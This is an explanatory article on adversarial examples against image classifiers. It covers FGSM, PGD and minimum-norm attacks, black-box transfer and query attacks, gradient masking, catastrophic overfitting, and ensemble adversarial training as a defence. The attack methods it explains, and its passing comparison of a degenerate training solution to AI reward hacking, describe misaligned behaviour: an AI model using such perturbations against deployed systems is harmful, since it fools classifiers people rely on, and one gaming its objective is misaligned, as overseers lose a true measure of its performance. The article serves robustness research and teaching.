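# Ensemble adversarial training, and testing neural-network defences with the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks

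## What is an adversarial example, and how is a defence against one tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) proposed defending a model by training it on adversarial examples computed on several other models. Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already published an attack, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, that uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that fools a model. The elastic-net attack (EAD) later adapted that search to a different measure of the change's size. Researchers use both attacks to test whether a defence works.

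This work repeatedly uses three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each an image of 784 grey pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an MNIST digit as a list x of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network's layers turn this list into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. If an animal classifier's logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the answer is "cat".

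Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it directly in terms of the logits z, where y is the correct class:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), summed over every wrong class i

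The loss for the cat above is 0.17. If a change to the picture moved the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the answer would become "dog" and the loss would rise to 1.05.

Training adjusts the model's internal weights, the parameters θ, to lower the loss. It does this by computing a gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and do the same calculation for the pixels. The resulting gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, and the sign of each entry shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would increase the loss.

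### Small changes with large effects

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that made the network output that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to distinguish from the original. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published in 2013) independently used gradients to evade several common kinds of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates earlier demonstrations against linear classifiers for spam filtering to 2004.

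These changes fool a network much more effectively than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues reduced one MNIST network's accuracy to zero using changes with a root mean square of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.1 and shifts of 0.1, the score moves by 7.84, easily enough to overturn a lead of two or three logits. Shifts of the same size in random directions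 mostly cancel, and would typically move the score by about 0.28. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers make them nearly so because near-linear models are easier to train.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, which is usually harder. Getting a model to label a picture of a cat as a dog may take a smaller change than getting it to answer "aeroplane", so results depend on how the experimenter picks the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

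### How large is a small change?

The difference between the adversarial example and the original is the perturbation, δ. Researchers measure its size with an Lp norm, and four are common. L0 counts the changed pixels, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L∞ is the largest single change. The first row below gives the size of a perturbation that changes 100 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 each, and the other two rows show alternatives.

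| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels changed by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 pixel changed from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels changed by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm. An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows the first and third perturbations but not the second, while an L2 limit of 1 allows the first two but not the third. The limit an experimenter sets is called the attacker's budget, ε. Papers often state L∞ budgets in brightness levels, so 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255.

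None of these norms matches human perception well, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within the limits they set. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, still defend using these norms. Resistance to small Lp perturbations does not imply resistance to realistic attacks, but a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call resisting small perturbations a "toy" problem and judge it still largely unsolved.

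### What the attacker knows

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. Without a threat model, nobody can say what would refute a claim of robustness. The assumption about what the attacker knows matters most for the experiments in later sections.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Few real attackers have this access, but Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming it, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public except a replaceable secret, such as a key. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

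In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the target model's parameters. One way to attack without them is to use transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example computed on one model to fool another. The attacker obtains or trains a source model, attacks it with full access, and submits the result to the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured how often this works between small MNIST models. Examples computed on one linear classifier fooled a similar one 87% of the time, while those from another linear classifier fooled a network with two hidden layers only 2% of the time. Examples computed on one such network fooled another of a different width 20% of the time, whereas random noise of somewhat greater size caused no errors on the same target. Examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

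The other way is to query the target repeatedly and learn from its outputs. Some services return a probability for each class, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the score changes. NIST calls such attacks score-based, or decision-based when the attacker sees only the final label. A decision-based attacker can still move along the boundary between two classes, keeping each step that stays misclassified and comes closer to the original image, but this takes more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, reports that the best of them need dozens of queries per example, while decision-based attacks need thousands. Experimenters therefore limit the number of queries, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) does, as well as the size of the perturbation.

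### Attacks by gradient, and training against them

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a linear two-class model, the FGSM perturbation is the worst possible within an L∞ budget. For a deep network, it is an approximation that treats the slope at the starting point as constant out to the edge of the budget, but it is often good enough to cause errors. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM caused a network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, was enough to change a large network's classification of a panda photograph.

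Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region if a step has left it. With an L∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Taking several steps lets PGD follow a curved loss surface, which FGSM cannot do. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 might take 20 steps of 2/255, often starting at a random point in the allowed region, and repeat the run from several such points.

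FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, in which the experimenter sets ε and the attack searches for the most damaging perturbation within that limit. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues' original search was of this kind, and so is the Carlini–Wagner attack. So is *DeepFool* (2015), which defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the label. A fixed-budget attack gives the robust accuracy at one value of ε, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if five correctly classified images have distances of 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6, the robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 1 and 20% at a budget of 2.

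Adversarial training uses an attack as part of the defence: compute adversarial examples during training, attach the correct labels, and fit the model to them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the perturbation that raises the loss most, and outside them, training picks the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. If training could drive the inner maximum close to zero for every input, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model.

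Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses whatever perturbation an attack finds instead. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is a good substitute. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that PGD might miss isolated perturbations with higher loss.

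### What a test can prove

A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable on that image, within the allowed size of change, but a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the attack took too few steps, followed a misleading gradient or started in the wrong place. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Random trials are weaker still, because if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

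A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. A better attack on the same images and with the same budget can lower that figure but not raise it. Combining attacks tightens the bound if the tester counts every image on which any attack succeeds. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, one attack fools it on 300 of those, a second fools it on 250, and 150 are common to both. Measured separately, the robust accuracies are 60% and 65%. Together, the attacks fool the model on 400 different images, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%.

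Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a lower bound requires a proof. Interval bound propagation, one method of proof, starts with the range of values that each pixel could take within the budget and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class still exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class, no perturbation in the budget can change the prediction, and the image is certified as robust. The ranges widen at each layer, so many robust images are not certified. Exact verification would identify every robust image, but the problem is NP-hard and in practice infeasible for large networks. Melis and colleagues express the bounds in terms of loss. The loss an attack achieves is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the certified loss. For accuracy the order reverses. If 470 of 1,000 images withstand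 every attack tried and 300 are certified, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 47%.

Each certificate covers only one input, one norm and one radius, and some methods guarantee the result only with high probability. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, whereas a single new adversarial example does not contradict a robust accuracy of 90%, which already allows for failures. Robust accuracy is also an average, so it does not show how easily an attack can succeed on the most vulnerable images.

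Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence for them depends on the strength of the attack used to test them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network equally on clean digits and FGSM examples, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it with the same attack they had used in training. A model can get such a score through gradient masking, in which its gradients fail to guide the attack to adversarial examples that still exist close by.

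## Why does training on one-step attacks give false robustness?

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because an N-step attack adds N gradient computations to each weight update. FGSM adds only one, which made one-step attacks attractive for datasets as large as ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on one-step attacks can produce a model that resists the attack used in training but is still fooled by other perturbations of the same size.

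### Two ways to make the training loss small

Training on FGSM examples replaces the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem with whatever loss FGSM happens to reach:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can bring this average close to zero in two ways. The model may be robust, meaning that no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss. Or harmful perturbations may still exist, but FGSM misses them because the slope of the loss at the original image no longer points towards them. Tramèr and colleagues call this second outcome a degenerate global minimum. A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible training loss, so further training cannot lower the loss by moving away from it.

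The degenerate solution exists because the same weights determine both the loss on a perturbed image and the perturbation that FGSM computes. Training can therefore lower the average loss either by making the classifier better or by making the attack worse. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. Because of this problem, their own defence takes some of its perturbations from other models, whose weights stay fixed.

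A one-dimensional example shows how the attack goes wrong. Suppose the input is a single number, the budget is 1, and the loss depends on the perturbation δ as follows:

| Perturbation δ | Loss |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.1 | max(0, 0.3 + δ) |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 − δ |
| 0.1 to 1 | 2(δ − 0.1) |

At the original input the loss is 0.1 and its slope is −1, so FGSM takes the largest allowed step in the negative direction and ends at δ = −1, where the loss is zero. The attack has lowered the loss it was supposed to raise, and the resulting example contains no error for training to correct. The true maximum loss is 1.8, at δ = 1, where the model gives the correct class a probability of only about 17%.

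The misleading slope covers a tenth of the allowed range. An attacker can get past it by taking a random step of half the allowed size, computing the slope there, and then using the other half for a second step. After a random step of +0.5, the slope is 2 and the second step reaches the maximum at δ = 1, but after a random step of −0.5, the loss and slope are both zero, so the attack stays there and fails.

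PGD can also miss the maximum of this curve. If it starts at the original input and takes small steps, it climbs to a minor peak at δ = −0.1, where the loss is 0.2, and stays close to it. It finds the true maximum only if it starts above 0.1, as 45% of random starting points do. Ten random starts would all miss it about once in 400 attempts, so careful testers restart PGD several times.

### The adversarially trained Inception v3

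Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had used one-step training on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Their attack, Step-LL, is a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the model considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The trained model resisted one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Because iterative examples transferred poorly between models, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the model should also be robust against black-box attackers.

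Tramèr and colleagues tested this conclusion by measuring how much of the maximum loss Step-LL could reach. Since the true maximum is unknown, they used an iterative attack's loss in its place. Over 1,000 test images, Step-LL reached on average 19% of that loss on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. They also measured the cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity fell from 0.13 on the standard network to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. Inception ResNet v2 gave similar results, with Step-LL's share of the loss falling from 17% to 8% after one-step training.

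This is gradient masking. The adversarially trained model's average gradient was larger than the standard model's, 0.17 against 0.10, but it pointed in the wrong direction for an attack. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature very close to the image, as in the one-dimensional example. In some other masked models, the gradient is close to zero and gives an attack no useful direction.

A black-box attacker does not need the masked gradient. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images. With a budget of 16/256, Step-LL examples computed on the model itself raised this to 26.6%, while those transferred from Inception v4, an undefended model, raised it to 36.3%. Whenever a transferred attack causes more errors than a white-box attack with the same budget, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples.

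The perturbations from the adversarially trained model were also weaker against other models. They gave a standard Inception ResNet v2 an error rate of 30.8%, compared with 38.0% for perturbations from the standard Inception v3. If the model had only learned to recognise its own FGSM-like perturbations, those perturbations should have stayed just as harmful to other models.

### Adding a random first step

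To escape the curved region, Tramèr and colleagues put a random step before the gradient step. Their attack, R+FGSM, splits the budget ε into a random part α and a remainder:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

R+Step-LL does the same with the least likely class. Both still need only one gradient computation. The table gives error rates on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/256. The random step uses half of this limit. The last column shows results for an iterative version of Step-LL with two gradient steps.

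| Model | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random step followed by a gradient step did more damage than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps remained stronger. The random step also strengthened attacks on standard models by 6 to 10 points, so only a much larger gain, such as 38 points, is a sign of masking.

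An experiment on MNIST shows that testing with FGSM can be badly misleading. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, once with input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels during training, and once without. Against FGSM, the version without dropout had the lower error rate, 4.3% compared with 11.6%. Against R+FGSM, its error rate was 40.6%, while the version with dropout stayed at 11.1%. They believe that dropout made the training perturbations more varied, but it gave only marginal benefits on their other architectures.

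Training on R+FGSM instead did not help either. An MNIST network trained this way classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

### One-step training that works, until it collapses

Three years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter got one-step training to work by changing the random step (*Fast is better than free*, 2020). They start from a point drawn uniformly from the whole allowed region, take one FGSM step of size α, and clip the result to the budget. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten random starts.

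| Starting point in training | Step size α | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe the method as just as effective as PGD training. Its 46.06% matched the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but PGD training with the same modern speed-ups reached 50.69%, though it took 69 minutes instead of 12. The evidence that the robustness is real is stronger on MNIST. For small networks and a budget of 0.1, exact verification proved that 96.8% of test digits were robust after FGSM training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

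Robustness depends heavily on the details of the random step. When R+FGSM splits its budget in half, every pixel ends up changed by −ε, 0 or +ε, so training never covers the values in between. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks from ten random seeds with R+FGSM, and did the same with a uniform random start followed by a full step. Accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6% for R+FGSM, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have done far better than others. With the uniform start and full step, it averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation below 1 point.

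Wong and colleagues found that in the failed runs, accuracy under PGD was reasonable for much of the training, then fell to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM rose sharply. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Checking a single batch of images with a five-step PGD attack after each epoch is enough to detect it and stop training. With early stopping, the run that started from the original image kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on clean images was only 71%, compared with 85% for the full run.

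### What changes during the collapse

Wong and colleagues suspected that a random start helps by making the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by removing the diversity from PGD training. They set every pixel's change to +ε or −ε, so the model never trained on anything in between. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

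Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. For some pixels, the random step and the gradient step go in opposite directions and partly cancel. With a budget of 8/255 and Wong and colleagues' recommended step, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255. FGSM assumes that the loss is linear, and that assumption does less harm over a shorter distance. If this is right, a shorter step without randomness should work about as well, and it did. With early stopping in every case, plain FGSM training scored 36.4% with steps of 8/255 and 45.4% with steps of 7/255, while the random start scored 45.6%. However, the random start only raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero.

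Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the loss of linearity directly. Their gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there. In a CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM training, the collapse came around epoch 23:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
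| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, PGD's average loss had never exceeded FGSM's by more than 5%, so FGSM had been a good substitute for the worst case. Training was moving toward the robust solution and then switched to the degenerate one. The collapse can also occur in a shallow network. In a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any such filter in deep networks.

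Their remedy, GradAlign, adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, including 16/255, where the random start fails. But the penalty depends on gradients, so differentiating it makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

### Newer explanations

There is still no agreed explanation for why the collapse begins. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute it to the fixed step size. They attacked a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different sizes and found that its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The model had overfitted to particular distances, so a smaller perturbation could do more harm than a larger one. Similarly, in the one-dimensional example, FGSM reaches a loss of 0.2 with a step of 0.1 but zero with a step of 1. SORA therefore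 draws a random step size for each pixel and adjusts the range of sizes to the current curvature of the loss. It measures curvature by comparing the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the finished adversarial example, which adds almost no computation because training already computes both. In one FGSM run, a similar comparison gave warning of the collapse about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a remedy based on the choice of Lp norm, without random noise.

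Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare a collapsed model to one with a backdoor, which gives a predetermined answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. They propose that FGSM perturbations computed on a collapsed model contain a pattern that reveals the correct class, and that the model comes to rely on it. That would explain how a collapsed model can classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. To test this, they added a term to training that discourages perturbations from resembling the average for their class. With a budget of 16/255, this raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from zero to 34.0%. The result supports their explanation, although the extra term might stabilise training for some other reason. Their main remedy penalises weights far from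 their layer's average. Fine-tuning a collapsed model on clean images also helped, but the collapse tended to return.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a copy of an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by about three-quarters.

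This account bears more directly on Tramèr and colleagues' argument than the other two. They reasoned that a robust and a degenerate solution could have equally low training loss, and Pan found a robust and a collapsed network with nearly equal loss and no barrier between them. The account is better at explaining why training does not recover from a collapse than why the weights move towards one in the first place. Pan also found that short iterative attacks can fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the model.

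### How well the remedies work

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combines it with penalties on the difference between the logits for clean and attacked images. Training with the penalties alone collapsed in half of the CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs that also used the reset collapsed, but Pan concedes that this is still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

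*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network and training schedule. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255, along with Pan's later result under the same protocol. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks. NuAT penalises differences between clean and adversarial logits across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information during training.

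| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 min |
| Pan's method with reset | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 63 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the copy of each model that did best against PGD on validation images, which amounts to early stopping. The best one-step methods now roughly match PGD training on this task in about half the time or less. One-step training can therefore avoid false robustness, but it is less dependable than PGD training. NuAT's accuracy dropped to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where PGD training with weight averaging reached 26.9%. Another method, ELLE, averaged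 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Monitoring with PGD can also miss failures. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images after the model had lost its robustness on the test images.

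## How does ensemble adversarial training work, and why might it generalise?

One-step training can fail because the model's own weights determine the perturbations it trains on. In 2017 the known solution was to train on a stronger attack such as PGD, which required a lot of computation on ImageNet. Another option was to train a second network to generate the perturbations, but Tramèr and colleagues expected this to need careful tuning to keep the two networks balanced. They instead computed most of the perturbations on other models with fixed weights.

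The "ensemble" in the name is this set of source models. Training produces a single classifier, which then labels images on its own. Other defences deploy several models together and make them dissimilar, so that an adversarial example fools only a few of them. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists these defences as a separate category.

### The algorithm

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had described one-step training for ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They worked in minibatches, small groups of images that each produce one update of the weights, and replaced some of the clean images in each minibatch with adversarial versions. Ensemble adversarial training keeps this procedure but changes where the perturbations come from:

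1. Take several classifiers that already perform the task, and freeze their weights.
2. Draw a minibatch of images with their correct labels.
3. Pick a source model at random from the frozen classifiers and the model in training.
4. For half of the images, compute a one-step perturbation on that source. On ImageNet this is Step-LL.
5. Replace those images with their perturbed copies, clip the pixels to the valid range, and keep the correct labels.
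6. Compute the loss of the model in training on the whole minibatch, and update only that model's weights.
7. Return to step 2 until training converges.

Suppose the model in training has weights θ and a frozen source has weights φ. The loss on a perturbed image is then one of the following:

Perturbation from the model itself: L(θ, x + δ(θ), y)

Perturbation from a frozen source: L(θ, x + δ(φ), y)

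When δ depends on φ, training can lower the loss only by making the model classify the perturbed image better. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, if the source model's loss sloped upwards, FGSM would produce δ = 1 instead of δ = −1, and there would be an error for training to correct.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that perturbations from another model approximate the worst case well because adversarial examples transfer between models, but their figures suggest that the approximation is loose. A standard Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 43.8% of images with Step-LL perturbations computed on Inception v4, and 69.6% of images with Step-LL perturbations computed on itself. A model with a low training loss therefore resists attacks from models like those that generated its training perturbations, but other harmful perturbations may still exist within the budget.

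### The ImageNet set-up and its cost

Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks this way. The numbers in brackets are numbers of layers.

| Model in training | Frozen source models |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50) |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50), Inception ResNet v2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

They tested all three with attacks from the same hold-out models: Inception v4, ResNet v1 (50) and ResNet v2 (101). Some of these are closely related to the source models, which makes the test easier for the defence. But the hold-out models had the same training data as the defended models, which many real black-box attackers would not have.

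The separation is only partial because the model being trained is always one of the possible sources of perturbations. With two frozen sources, half of the training images are clean, a third are perturbed using the frozen models, and a sixth are perturbed using the model itself. With three frozen sources, the share perturbed using the model itself falls to an eighth.

Ensemble adversarial training took longer to converge. Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 needed 187 epochs (150,000 updates with minibatches of 32 images on each machine), while the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models needed 280 (450,000 updates with minibatches of 16). Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the harder adversarial examples and the smaller minibatches, which they used to fit all the models in memory. The difference was smaller for Inception ResNet v2, which needed 175 epochs compared with about 160 for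 a baseline model.

Because the source models never change, a developer can compute their gradients once for the whole training set and store them. With n − 1 frozen sources, only about one minibatch in n then needs a new gradient computation for the attack. Tramèr and colleagues did not do this, and a rough estimate suggests that the savings alone would not have offset the slower convergence. If one forward and backward pass over the training set takes one unit of compute and the attack covers half of the images, ordinary one-step training takes 1.5 units per epoch, or about 280 units over 187 epochs. Ensemble training with two frozen sources and stored gradients takes about 1.17 units per epoch, or about 330 units over 280 epochs. However, storing the gradients would also free memory for larger minibatches, which might shorten training.

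A defence saves much more computation when it trains on many-step attacks and never generates them from the model being trained. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, trained a single model on PGD examples computed in advance on a few public models. Generating the examples took as much computation as 16 epochs of PGD training, but each epoch of training on them took only a fifth as much as a PGD epoch. A run of 50 epochs was therefore equivalent to 26 epochs of PGD training.

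### Is it the decoupling or the variety?

Tramèr and colleagues give two reasons why the method should help. The first is decoupling: the perturbations are computed on other models, so the model being trained cannot weaken them. The second is variety, because using several source models exposes the trained model to more kinds of perturbation and makes it less likely to fit the peculiarities of one source. They concluded that decoupling was the main benefit and that variety added only a little.

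Their evidence is a comparison of the two Inception v3 models. With two frozen sources, the highest error rate under attacks from the hold-out models was 34.0%, compared with 40.8% after ordinary one-step training. Adding a third frozen source lowered this rate only to 33.4%, and it raised the error rate under white-box Step-LL from 30.0% to 43.3% because the model now trained on fewer of its own perturbations.

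A measurement of gradient masking also supports decoupling, because models that trained less on their own perturbations distorted the one-step attack less. Ordinary one-step training had reduced Step-LL's loss from 19% to 7% of an iterative attack's loss. The figure was 13% with two frozen sources and 18% with three.

But the ImageNet comparison does not cleanly separate the two explanations. Moving from no frozen source to two adds both decoupling and variety, and moving from two to three also changes the share of perturbations that come from the model itself. An MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues separates them better, because it includes models trained with a single frozen source of their own architecture. The table gives average error rates over 12 transferred attacks with a budget of 0.3.

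| Network | No frozen source | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two convolutional layers | 7.7% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| B: three convolutional layers, input dropout | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| C: two convolutional layers, tanh units | 18.7% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| D: fully connected layers | 23.5% | 28.0% | 15.6% |

For networks A and C, one frozen source brought most of the improvement, as expected if decoupling explains the benefit. Network D got worse with one source and much better with three, so its improvement came entirely from the variety of sources. Tramèr and colleagues found that D was close to linear and less prone to the degenerate solution, which may be why decoupling helped it little. Part of the gain from three sources could also come from overlap with the test, since the test attacks came from freshly trained copies of A, B, C and D, and three of those four architectures had served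 as sources.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) criticised the method, arguing that a set of pre-trained models gives too little variety and has to be trained first. The *PubDef* experiments suggest that the kind of source model matters far more than the number. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public CIFAR-10 models into four groups: normally trained, adversarially trained for L∞, adversarially trained for L2, and trained to withstand image corruption. They trained their defence against one model from each group, picking one of the four at random at each iteration. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised robust accuracy by only about one point. Leaving out the L2 model lowered it by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it by 31.7.

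All the frozen models in the 2017 ImageNet experiment were normally trained, so adding a third one could reveal little about variety in general. The finding that variety adds little probably does not extend beyond sets of similar models.

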